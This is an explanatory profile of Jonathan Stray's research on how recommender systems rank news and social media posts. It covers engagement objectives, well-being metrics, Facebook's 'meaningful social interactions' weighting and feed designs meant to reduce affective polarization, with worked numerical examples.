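# Jonathan Stray on aligning recommender systems with well-being

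## From computational journalism to the question of who should see what, 2010 to 2019

Jonathan Stray is a computer scientist and journalist who studies how the software that selects news and social media posts affects people's lives and their political conflicts. He is a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Newspaper editors have always chosen which few of the day's stories to show readers. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube now use software to make that choice separately for each user, and Stray works on what goal that software should pursue.

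After developing graphics software at Adobe, Stray moved to Hong Kong in 2009 to work as a freelance reporter. From 2010 to 2012 he was an editor at the Associated Press (AP) news agency in New York. His personal website also lists work as a data journalist at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and a decade of teaching in Columbia University's double master's programme in computer science and journalism. He then held a research fellowship at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, where he studied "the societal effects of optimization", according to The New Modality's *Jonathan Stray, Writer & Researcher*. In June 2021 CHAI (2021) announced his arrival as a visiting scholar.

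Stray published early essays on news at Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of journalism, and later ones on Medium, a public blogging platform. Stray's personal blog has covered propaganda, algorithmic fairness, campaign finance forms and the origin of banks. Stray's other writing includes academic papers and Mediators Foundation's *Better Conflict Bulletin*, a weekly newsletter about political conflict in the United States. Its stated aim is to make that conflict better without ending it.

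### How a feed puts posts in order

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or news stories, for each user. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the usual design from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. The system starts with everything it could show. Automated filters remove or flag forbidden material, and a fast, rough model cuts possibly millions of items to about 500 candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, and a last step adjusts the order so that, for example, one author or one political story does not fill the screen.

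On most platforms the score is mainly a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Statistical models estimate from past behaviour how likely this user is to like, comment on or share this post, and the company decides how much each action counts. Suppose a platform uses the formula

score = 1 × Pr(like) + 5 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share)

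where Pr means "probability of", and has three posts to arrange for one user. The numbers are invented.

| Post | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about a politician | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.22 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Report on a council vote | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The angry post ranks first. If the company weights all three actions equally, the photo ranks first with 0.35, ahead of the angry post with 0.29 and the council report with 0.14. But no set of positive weights can lift the council report above the angry post, because this user is less likely to like it, to comment on it and to share it. Only a term for something other than engagement could do that. Thorburn and colleagues point out that real platforms do include such terms, for instance a penalty for items that are probably low-quality news.

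A formula of this kind is an objective function, which gives each possible outcome a single score that an algorithm tries to maximize. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains in its account of AI design that the score stands in for an abstract goal. Comments and shares are therefore proxy metrics, measurable quantities used in place of an outcome that matters but is hard to measure, such as whether the post was worth the user's time.

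In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One reason proxies tend to fail in this way is that people adapt to them. For example, publishers who learn that comments bring readers will write whatever draws comments. In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) reviewed real cases and concluded that people will game metrics and that relying on metrics favours short-term results.

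Goodhart's law can also hold when nobody cheats. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error between them. An item can have a high M because G is high or because ξ is. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that the law holds only very weakly. If huge errors are common enough, with a thicker-tailed distribution than the goal's, a higher M goes with a *lower* G among the top-scoring items. In a feed, pushing engagement as high as possible would then bring up posts that users value less. A platform would have to measure whether the errors in its engagement data have such tails.

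### Overview: sorting documents for a reporter

Stray's first big project in algorithmic selection was for reporters with too much to read. It was a work of computational journalism, reporting that relies on algorithms to collect, sort or analyse material. In December 2010 Stray took 11,616 of the 391,832 US military reports that WikiLeaks had released as the Iraq War Logs and plotted each as a dot, with similarly worded reports close together. *Overview* (Brehmer, Ingram and colleagues, 2014), a paper Stray co-wrote, describes how the dots formed clusters that cut across the categories already attached to the reports. The "criminal incidents", for example, included distinct clusters about abductions and blindfolding. The plot offered no way to open a cluster and work through it. Reporters could do that with the software, also called Overview, which the Associated Press developed with researchers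 at the University of British Columbia and a grant from the Knight Foundation.

Stray explained the method to reporters with three tiny documents in MediaShift's *How a Computer Can Organize Thousands of Documents for a Reporter* (2013). Overview first deletes capitals, punctuation and words like "the" and "on", which are too common to help identify a topic. The three documents become "cat sat mat cat chased rat", "cat slept all day mat" and "rat ran across floor". Overview then counts the words, ignoring their order. To compare two documents, it multiplies the counts of each word they share and adds up the results. "Cat" occurs twice in the first document and once in the second (2 × 1), and "mat" occurs once in each (1 × 1), so their similarity is 3. The first and third documents share only "rat" and score 1, while the second and third share no words and score 0. Overview therefore puts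 the first two documents in one folder and leaves out the third.

The working version also looks at two-word phrases, which catches people's names, and gives more weight to terms that are rare in the collection as a whole. It corrects for document length by treating each document's counts as a vector and dividing the similarity by the product of the two vectors' lengths. On the plain counts above, the 3 becomes 3/√(8 × 5), or about 0.47, and the 1 becomes 1/√(8 × 4), or about 0.18. Overview then splits the collection into groups of similar documents and keeps splitting the groups until it has a tree of folders. It labels each folder with keywords and notes whether some, most or all of the folder's documents contain them.

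Overview ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish soldiers shooting civilians from civilians shooting soldiers. Stray thought reporters had to know this because they were using the software to help decide what they would never read.

In 2012 a reporter in Tulsa, Oklahoma, loaded 5,996 emails into the software to follow up an anonymous tip about mismanagement and conflicts of interest among city hall, the police and police equipment vendors. Over 18 days the reporter worked through the tree from left to right, opened about 70% of the messages and wrote notes on 129 important ones, which became part of the published story. That October an AP reporter wanted to compare the campaign statements of Paul Ryan, then the Republican candidate for vice president, with his letters to federal agencies. Scanning errors in the 8,680 pages had made keyword search useless, but enough words were readable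 for clustering to work, and the reporter isolated the 176 pages of genuine letters in half a day.

A third reporter had to prove that New York's legislature had passed no bill to increase oversight of police misconduct, a claim that one missed document would have disproved. The reporter went through the titles and keywords of 1,680 bills in about four hours. The finding took up one paragraph of a story that became a finalist for a 2014 Pulitzer Prize.

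Overview's designers had expected people to explore a collection to discover what was in it, but in four of the six cases that Brehmer and colleagues studied, the reporter already had a suspicion and wanted to check it. There is some evidence that Overview is useful, but it is limited. The developers did the evaluation themselves, acknowledge that they saw mostly successes, and did not compare users with reporters who worked without the tool. About 200 people a month used it, and the developers knew of nine published stories. When five journalists tried an early web version, all found it confusing. Stray (2014) concluded in *Algorithms Are Not Enough* that making a tool reporters can use takes far more than good algorithms.

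### The limits of automated news judgment

Overview let the reporter decide what mattered. In *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Investigative Journalism*, Stray (2019) asked how much further automation could go, and found that only a few investigations had used AI, each in a narrow way. He counted about a dozen successes in GIJN's *Beyond the Hype*, a summary for reporters.

The best of them was "License to Betray", the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*'s 2016 investigation of doctors who had sexually abused patients and kept their licences. The reporters collected more than 100,000 disciplinary records from state websites, labelled several hundred by hand, and trained a standard statistical classifier to find similar ones, which picked out 6,000 likely documents. Stray notes in *Making Algorithms Work for Reporting* that the classifier takes barely a dozen lines of code, whereas reading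 the documents took several more months. The newspaper ended up with 2,400 cases.

In his 2019 paper, Stray uses examples like this to identify several obstacles. Governments and companies hold much of the evidence and will not simply hand it over. A newsroom may use a custom model for only one story, so it cannot spread the cost. It also needs to be nearly certain before it accuses anyone. If a model were right about 95% of 6,000 flagged doctors, a newspaper that trusted it would defame 300 people. Stray therefore thought the best near-term use of AI was preparing data, such as extracting figures from thousands of differently laid out forms or matching names across databases.

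Stray wrote that AI could not yet summarize legal documents and that progress on such tasks would be slow, but language models improved faster than he predicted, within a few years. His argument about cost is also weaker now. Jordaan (2025) reports in *Divining data* that the *New York Times* now builds tools around patterns that recur between investigations. His points about access and accuracy have held up better. CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, a June 2026 briefing, still describes investigations as one-off projects with hidden or messy data, where the stakes require human checking.

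Better models do not remove the remaining obstacle, which is turning the criteria for newsworthiness into code. The 2019 paper argues that this is hard because those criteria are "deeply sociopolitical". A programmer can write them by hand, as the *Los Angeles Times* did with software that produced a story for every earthquake of magnitude 3.0 or more, but such rules are arbitrary and rigid. A system can instead learn from editors' past choices, as one at Reuters did to judge the newsworthiness of tweets, but it will then reproduce the editors' biases, and a more capable model would reproduce them more faithfully.

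### Interest, effects and agency

Engagement ranking selects items based on users' behaviour instead of hand-written rules or editors' examples. Stray had objected to that approach seven years earlier in *Who should see what when?* (2012), an essay for Nieman Lab. He complained that the people building personalized news were mostly technologists who chose stories to maximize clicks. He argued that if news has a civic role beyond entertainment, there should be better reasons for choosing which stories people see.

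The essay begins with the scarcity of attention, which Stray thought usually limited journalism more than the amount reporters produced. A solid daily newspaper carried a couple of hundred items, while the AP alone produced about 15,000 text stories a day. Twitter users posted 400 million tweets a day, so even if only one in a million deserved attention, that would be 400 a day. No single set of headlines can represent everything that matters, and Stray doubted that there was any correct way for an editor to choose one, except for a few enormous events such as natural disasters and revolutions.

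Stray argues that print and broadcasting had to send everyone the same news, and journalists came to mistake this technical limit for an ideal. He also thinks the idea of a single public never made much sense. He borrows from the philosopher John Dewey, who in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) defined a public as a group of people united by an issue that affects them. By that definition there are many publics, and Stray adds that each person belongs to several at once, for example as a student, a mother and an astronomer. He traces journalism's emphasis on the day's events to a time when readers could rarely look up yesterday's paper.

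Stray proposed replacing the common front page with three tests for whether you should see a story, any one of which is enough. Under *interest*, you should see a story if you go looking for it, which requires good search and a way to follow a story over time. Under *effects*, you should see it if it affects you or any of your communities, and Stray suggested that newsrooms find those people by borrowing marketers' targeting techniques. Under *agency*, you should see it if you might be able to do something about it, whether or not it affects you, and you should see it when you could act.

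In an invented example, a city council proposes to scrap a night bus and will hold a public hearing in three weeks. A hospital cleaner who rides that bus home qualifies to see the story under effects, and also under agency because she can speak at the hearing. The best time to show it to her may be a few days before the hearing, when a news feed would normally have buried it. An official in the state transport department lives a hundred miles away and has never taken the bus, but qualifies under agency because he controls a fund that could pay for it. A man across town who drives everywhere qualifies under neither. If he searches for the bus number, he qualifies under interest, and the story should be easy to find. A click-maximizing feed could easily fail to show the story to the cleaner and the official if neither usually clicks on council news.

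The tests are better reasons to show someone a story than clicks are, but they are much harder to compute. A platform records every click automatically, whereas it would have to guess who rides the night bus and who controls a transport fund, and guessing well would require a lot of personal data. The tests also don't rank the stories that pass, so they don't help someone who has fifty such stories and time for five. Stray's later point about newsworthiness applies here too, since "affects" and "might be able to act" are judgments that someone has to turn into code. In a 2020 paper on well-being, Stray took up the question of what a platform could measure instead of clicks.

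The driver will search for the bus only if he already knows that something is happening to it, and a feed that runs on the three tests may never tell him. Stray raised this objection in the essay, asking what would happen to wider horizons and a shared view of events. He answers it only in part. The agency test, which he calls the most social and empathetic of the three, does show other people's troubles to those who could help. He grants that there are good reasons to see a story beyond these three, but treats the choice among them as an aesthetic one, because "there is no right path through culture".

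That works better for films and novels than for politics. The driver votes in council elections. If his vote counts as agency over the bus, every voter in the city passes the test for every council story, and the test no longer narrows anything down. If it doesn't count, he will help choose the next council without having heard what the current one did to the cleaner's bus.

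## Well-being metrics as goals for algorithms and their makers, 2020 to 2025

In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), written while he was at the Partnership on AI, Stray proposed that companies adopt well-being metrics as goals. A well-being metric is a tested measure of how well people's lives or communities are going. Platforms can ask people how their lives are going, as social scientists have long done. One of the simplest metrics is people's rating of their satisfaction with their life as a whole, from 0 to 10. These ratings correlate with how people make major life decisions and are about equally reliable across cultures. Larger sets of metrics, such as the OECD's Better Life Index, also include air pollution, voter turnout and whether people feel safe walking alone at night.

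### One metric for the team and the algorithm

Stray starts by comparing a company's numerical targets to an algorithm's objective function, since staff try to find whatever raises the number. YouTube, for example, set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, and its engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time. In 2016 they found about 150, which together would add about 35% if each added only 0.2%.

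The same metric can therefore guide both the team and the algorithm, as Stray wants. A new term in the objective function can only change which posts people see and in what order, while a team whose managers judge it by users' well-being could change anything about the product, for instance by replacing the ranked feed with a chronological list.

Stray chose *community* well-being because adding up individual scores can miss a lot. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street may please every driver while increasing traffic for residents, who may not use the app. Average well-being can also rise while life gets worse in one city or for one group. Tolerance and trust exist between people, so a survey of each person's own satisfaction may not measure them.

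An alternative is to let people adjust their own feeds, which Stray considers essential but insufficient. He argues that people can manage only a few settings, that most will leave them alone, and that choices that suit each person can still add up to a bad result for everyone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Stray co-wrote, reports that on most platforms at most a few percent of users touch the ranking controls. It also cites an internal document from Meta, Facebook's parent company, about hiding the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned this feature on themselves, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. The default clearly matters, although 65% did change it, more than Stray's argument would lead one to expect.

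Stray's proposed process has five steps:

1. Identify the community that the change is meant to serve, which may include people who don't use the product.
2. Choose a well-being metric with that community's help.
3. Judge the product team by the metric.
4. Put the metric into the objective function, or use it to evaluate other design changes.
5. Measure what happens to people and adjust, replacing the metric if necessary.

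The company should be open about all of this so that outsiders can take part. As a template for the second step, Stray describes a project in which researchers worked with a food charity's donors, volunteer drivers and recipients. Each group helped build a model of its own priorities, such as how to weigh a driver's travel time against a neighbourhood's poverty. The models then voted on where each donation should go. Stray left it to future research to try this on a large commercial platform.

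He also considers what it would cost. A shop that tests a low-carbon ranking against its old sales records will always find that a ranking aimed only at profit was the most profitable. But those records can't show how customers and suppliers would respond to the new ranking. Organic food, for example, usually costs more to produce, yet is 22 to 35% more profitable worldwide. Stray argues that a company can't tell from its old data whether doing good will be profitable, though he doesn't claim it always will be.

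### Facebook and YouTube

Stray reconstructed two cases from public posts, interviews and financial reports. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". The change was based on research suggesting that passive scrolling provokes envy, while active contact with other people builds social ties. Facebook told investors that it measured these interactions by asking a panel of thousands of people what they had found most meaningful. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed, Facebook's main stream of posts, would favour posts likely to start conversations.

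Facebook estimated that its changes had cut the time people spent on it by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. From this, Stray concluded that the new goal carried significant weight in the ranking. But the estimate is for the last quarter of 2017 and covers video recommendations and other "quality changes". It doesn't measure the effect of the News Feed overhaul, which came later.

YouTube had switched from maximizing views to maximizing watch time, on the theory that a person who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than one who watches all of a one-minute video. From 2015 it also asked viewers whether particular recommendations had satisfied them, and it later used survey-based satisfaction in its ranking. Separately, it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on the stove. Watch time was down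 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen further.

This suggests that such changes don't have to lose money, though the account comes from a YouTube executive. It is also weak evidence for well-being metrics, because YouTube demoted the videos as a matter of policy. Stray had to assume that viewer satisfaction was analogous to well-being, a term YouTube had not used in its public statements.

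Stray criticizes Facebook and YouTube for aiming to help individuals rather than communities. He found no record that either company had consulted the people it meant to help, and neither had published results, even for its own metric. The paper discloses that the Partnership on AI received donations from Facebook and from Google, YouTube's owner. Stray received no money from them for the article and declared no conflict of interest.

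### Adding a survey answer to the score

A company cannot survey every user about every post, so it surveys a small fraction of users, trains a model to predict how any user would answer, and adds the prediction to the post's ranking score. In Hendrix's interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), Stray points out that this uses the same technology as predicting clicks.

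As a toy example, take the angry post, the holiday photo and the council report again, with new invented numbers and the formula

score = Pr(click) + w × Pr(worth it)

where Pr(worth it) is the predicted chance that this user would call the post worth their time, and w is the weight that the company gives to the survey.

| Post | Pr(click) | Pr(worth it) | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
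|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about a politician | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Report on a council vote | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Someone still has to choose w, and the choice changes the ranking. Ranking by clicks alone puts the angry post first and the council report last. At w = 0.5, the photo ranks first and the angry post last. Above w = 0.75, the council report ranks first.

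Real predictions are usually less informative than those in the table. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. If a model is calibrated, so that 70% of people say yes when it predicts 0.70, the correlation equals the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the yes-or-no answers. For the table, this is 0.205/0.499, or about 0.41. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions would be half as far apart, and the company would have to double w to get the same order.

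### What became of meaningful social interactions

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked many internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report, described the points system behind the new goal. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of a group or strangers. According to an internal note reported by KVIA, a Texas television station, Facebook had set the weights by predicting how many more original posts people would write if they received more likes or comments.

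Facebook had told investors about a survey, but these points counted what users did, and the company chose them to get people to post. It had a commercial reason to do so, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

An angry comment could earn a post as many points as a kind one. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained in 2018 that divisive posts were doing best. One, about things that white people are "guilty of saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Neither was neutral, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the party was excusing its own conduct, but Facebook's own researchers also found that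 misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the credit that civic and health posts got for the comments and shares they were likely to attract further down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this limited false content. Staff then proposed extending the change to other posts. According to a memo about their meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, a goal that Facebook had adopted in the name of well-being.

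Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, replied for Facebook that the newspaper had cherry-picked quotations and that rejecting one idea did not mean ignoring research. His general point is fair, but he did not discuss this metric. Facebook had been counting an "angry" reaction as five likes. When it later cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active, Nieman Lab (2021) reported. Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. By 2022, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *Unpacking Meta’s pivot to an open graph and short-form video*, Meta was turning from friends' posts to a "discovery engine" that recommends material from outside a user's circle.

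The leak also contained the kind of outcome data that Stray had lacked in 2020. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. In another 2018 test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

Facebook was therefore not a success for the 2020 proposal, but it was not a fair test either, because the company is not known to have consulted any community, based its metric on behaviour, and did not publish the results. If it had published them in 2018, outsiders could have pressed for changes three years sooner. The episode does show that a metric can direct what both a team and an algorithm do, as Stray said it could, and that this is dangerous when the metric is poor.

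A harder problem, even for a well-meaning company, is that surveys like the one of 100,000 people may not detect the small effects of ranking changes on well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance threshold, a company needs about 6,300 people in each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. A team that makes 150 small changes a year could not test each one this way.

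Such null results don't prove that feeds are harmless, however. If the party in Poland posted more attacks, people with either the old or the new ranking could see them, so comparing the two groups would miss that part of the damage.

### Choices and preferences

Even before the leak, Stray was looking for a better approach than optimizing one metric at a time. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) examined how companies had dealt with clickbait, misinformation and little-known musicians' lack of exposure. They found that staff commonly notice a problem, collect labelled examples, train a model on them and adjust the ranking. This works, but usually only after the problem has spread, and it favours problems that the designers and their friends happen to notice. One fix can also cause the next problem, as when optimizing for time spent instead of clicks reduces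 clickbait but encourages overuse. The paper's suggestions include asking users for considered judgments. For example, a platform could show users a summary of their past month, give them time to reflect and ask how well it matched their goals.

In March 2022 Stray, Luke Thorburn and Priyanjana Bengani published a Medium article on why such questions are necessary. According to CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), they argued that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them. People choose with poor information, act on impulse or settle for what is on offer. Clicks are also ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues point out that someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress.

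Survey answers are also flawed, because people give answers that make them look good and small changes in wording alter the results. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who co-wrote the 2024 paper, describes the answers as what people "want to want". This is useful to know, but it is not obvious that it should always outweigh what people do.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) developed the general idea into something closer to an engineering plan. Its 21 authors included staff from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. The main example is a news service that wants readers to understand several political perspectives. The service's team first studies what could go wrong, since showing people opposing views sometimes backfires. It asks human raters whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, and trains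 a model on their judgments. Before changing the ranking, it considers other designs, such as links to different viewpoints below each story. Changing the ranking is awkward because diversity is a property of a list, so the software has to score whole lists as well as single articles.

The team then tries the new ranking on a small group of users and, if engagement falls, negotiates with colleagues over whether the gain is worth the loss. It sets a limit on how far later product changes may reduce diversity. After launch, it keeps checking whether the model matches human judgment and whether readers are becoming more tolerant.

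The limit on later changes is a useful addition to the 2020 process. But the community now has almost no role, because the authors were describing usual practice, in which the product team picks the metric. The example also assumes that readers see too little diversity and that more would make them tolerant, and the authors say the evidence for both assumptions is mixed. They also note that nobody had yet effectively turned ideas like Stray's 2012 tests into algorithms.

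### Can anyone measure alignment?

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender objected more bluntly, saying they did not know how to measure whether a recommender was aligned with its users' interests and so could not tell whether it was getting better. Users would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones. But they might ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and if they cancelled after getting the documentaries, it would be unclear what they had really wanted. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so it already has a reason to offer what people will pay for.

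Subscriptions are a better guide to value than clicks, but a person can pay for a service every month and still wish they watched less of it. Subscriptions also leave out effects on everyone else. Stray and his co-authors accept that there is no single definition of value to measure. They propose borrowing the social sciences' tests for hard-to-observe quantities, which check whether a metric gives the same result when repeated, agrees with accepted measures of the same thing, and differs from measures of other things, though a metric that passes all three can still cover only part of what matters.

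Companies have had more success with narrower questions. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a day-long workshop about ranking signals other than engagement, such as survey answers or ratings of content quality. The 18 participants included staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another analysis, Facebook used clicks on the X that removes a post to predict what people would dislike. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

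Dropping quality signals can also look good at first. When Facebook removed many of them for a random group of users, those users were viewing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users.

These results answer the engineer when the goal is specific, because a team can tell whether bullying or misinformation has gone down. They don't establish that anyone's life is better, and the idea of well-being has narrowed from life satisfaction to whether a post was worth someone's time. Iyer is content with that and told Hendrix that debates about social media's overall effect on well-being are a distraction. Stray said in the same interview that the failure to change broad measures didn't show that changing them was impossible, partly because people may see similar material on other platforms. He was preparing an experiment to find out more.

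### From proposal to policy

The 2020 process depended on companies choosing to adopt it. *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls for requirements that overlap with much of it. Platforms would have to publish the weights in their ranking formulas and the metrics by which they judge product teams. Minors would get feeds designed for long-term value by default. Platforms would also have to withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. Under such rules, the public would have known in 2018 that comments were weighted at 30 points.

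Companies' practices have changed less. The institute's follow-up, *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, found that companies still often tie employees' incentives to engagement and that most platforms run no comparison longer than three months. It called the use of surveys in recommendations "far from pervasive", which suggests that the companies at the 2024 workshop were unusually keen on them. Pinterest uses surveys about inspiration and relevance to check new models before launch. Meta has added a model based on user surveys to the ranking of Reels, Facebook's short videos, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*. The improvements it reported included more likes, shares and follows.

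## From well-being to political conflict, 2021 to 2023

Asking users whether a post was worth their time can miss the harm the post does to relations between groups. A voter may enjoy an hour of posts mocking the other party, and say so in a survey, while the people mocked grow more hostile. Stray's 2020 paper pointed out that tolerance and trust exist between people, and in 2021 he made political conflict his main subject. He told Hendrix (2021), in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, that he had spent three or four years asking what polarization is and how recommender systems relate to it.

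### What makes one conflict better than another

Issue polarization is the distance between political sides on policy questions such as gun control. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. Either can occur without the other. Neighbours may disagree completely about abortion and still lend each other tools, or agree on most policies and not speak because they vote differently.

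Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group from 0 to 100. Stray (2023) explains in *Orienting AI Toward Peace* that the usual score is the difference between people's ratings of their own side and the other side. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. The gap falls to 40 if they raise the other party's rating to 40, but also if they lower their own party's rating to 65 and still give the other party 25. Anyone using the gap as a goal therefore has to look at both ratings.

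Stray wants better conflict, not necessarily less of it. He draws on the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who wrote in 1969 that destructive conflict tends to expand until it no longer depends on its original cause, with threats and deception replacing persuasion. In constructive conflict, the two sides may share a goal and argue about how to reach it. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe similarly distinguishes enemies, whom people try to destroy, from adversaries, whose right to fight for their position people accept.

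Stray takes the idea of conflict transformation from the peacebuilder John Paul Lederach. It means changing a conflict from destructive to constructive rather than suppressing or ending it. Lederach had worked with people who distrusted talk of "resolution" because they suspected it would cover up injustices that needed fixing. Stray's example of conflict transformation is democracy, in which "we're going to vote instead of hitting each other with sticks".

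### Showing people the other side

*Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) applied this idea to feeds. Stray does not think social media is the main cause of national polarization. In the United States, polarization has grown fastest among older people, who use the internet less, and many rich countries with heavy social media use have not become more polarized.

Experiments that asked people to stop using Facebook also gave mixed results. In the United States, leaving Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections slightly reduced an index of polarization based largely on policy positions. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance became more polarized, apparently because their offline social circles were so uniform. Stray bases his case for intervening on the reach of social media, regardless of how much it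 contributes to polarization.

A company can intervene at three stages: moderation determines which posts are available, ranking determines who sees them, and the interface determines what people can do with them. Adding a "respect" button would be a small interface change. In one experiment, people were more willing to click "respect" than "like" on posts they disagreed with.

Showing people more posts from the other side, the obvious idea at the ranking stage, can backfire. The idea follows from the theory of the filter bubble, which holds that personalized feeds polarize people by surrounding them with views they already hold. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) found the backfire effect in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a random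 selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. They didn't tell participants what to expect from the account, which retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent voices on the opposing side.

Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who did not. For the 53 who answered every question about the tweets correctly, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats moved slightly left, but the shift was too small to rule out chance.

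This is weaker evidence for Stray's purposes than it first appears, because the scale measured views on policy. These Republicans may have disliked Democrats no more than before, and by Stray's definitions, wider disagreement about policy need not be destructive. The tweets also came from political elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarization. Stray told Hendrix that in an experiment, subscribing to such outlets for a month had lowered affective polarization by one point. Affective polarization had been rising by about half a point a year, so the drop would undo two years' growth if it lasted.

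Stray thinks the tone of the contact matters. A review of about 500 studies found that contact between groups generally reduces prejudice, and it tends to work best when people meet as equals with a common goal. Arguments with strangers online rarely meet those conditions. He therefore suggested that recommender systems show people the other side's clearest and most courteous arguments. Companies already had software for detecting toxic posts, and they could train similar models on conversations that human raters had labelled as good or bad arguments.

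Stray's 2023 slides include a test of whether software can make such judgments. Human raters and language models scored political speech on the Dignity Index, an eight-point scale from contempt to dignity. The humans' weighted average error was 0.52 points, compared with 0.64 for a model trained for the task and 0.80 for Anthropic's Claude when given no examples. The least accurate of the five human raters had an error of 0.84, so both of these early models were within the human range.

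### Measuring polarization, and perhaps optimizing it

Even so, Stray doubted that adding civil opposing views would work, because nobody was known to have tried it at scale and a fix for the United States might fail in Azerbaijan. He proposed that platforms first measure polarization, with feeling thermometers for instance, and show the results to managers who make product decisions. Eventually a company might train a model to predict how a post will change people's feelings and use the prediction in ranking:

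score = predicted engagement − w × predicted increase in the feeling gap

where w is the weight the company gives to avoiding polarization. Stray called this a scary thought. His reason for considering it is that fear and anger make people more politically active, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement may learn to stoke division even if nobody intended it to. Leaving polarization out of the objective function does not make the algorithm neutral.

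A formula like this needs more information than any survey can supply directly. If a month of opposing news moves the thermometer by one point, the effect of a single post is far too small to measure, and a model would have to estimate it from large groups of people or from the post's wording. In the later abstract of *Designing recommender systems to depolarize*, Stray added a warning that using any metric as a target may do harm.

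Other researchers soon tried a version that relies on wording. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) describes a feed whose objective function includes a measure of democratic attitudes. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, moving posts down the feed or replacing them reduced animosity between parties, though less among strong partisans. The team had not yet tested the method in people's own feeds.

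### How distribution rewards escalation

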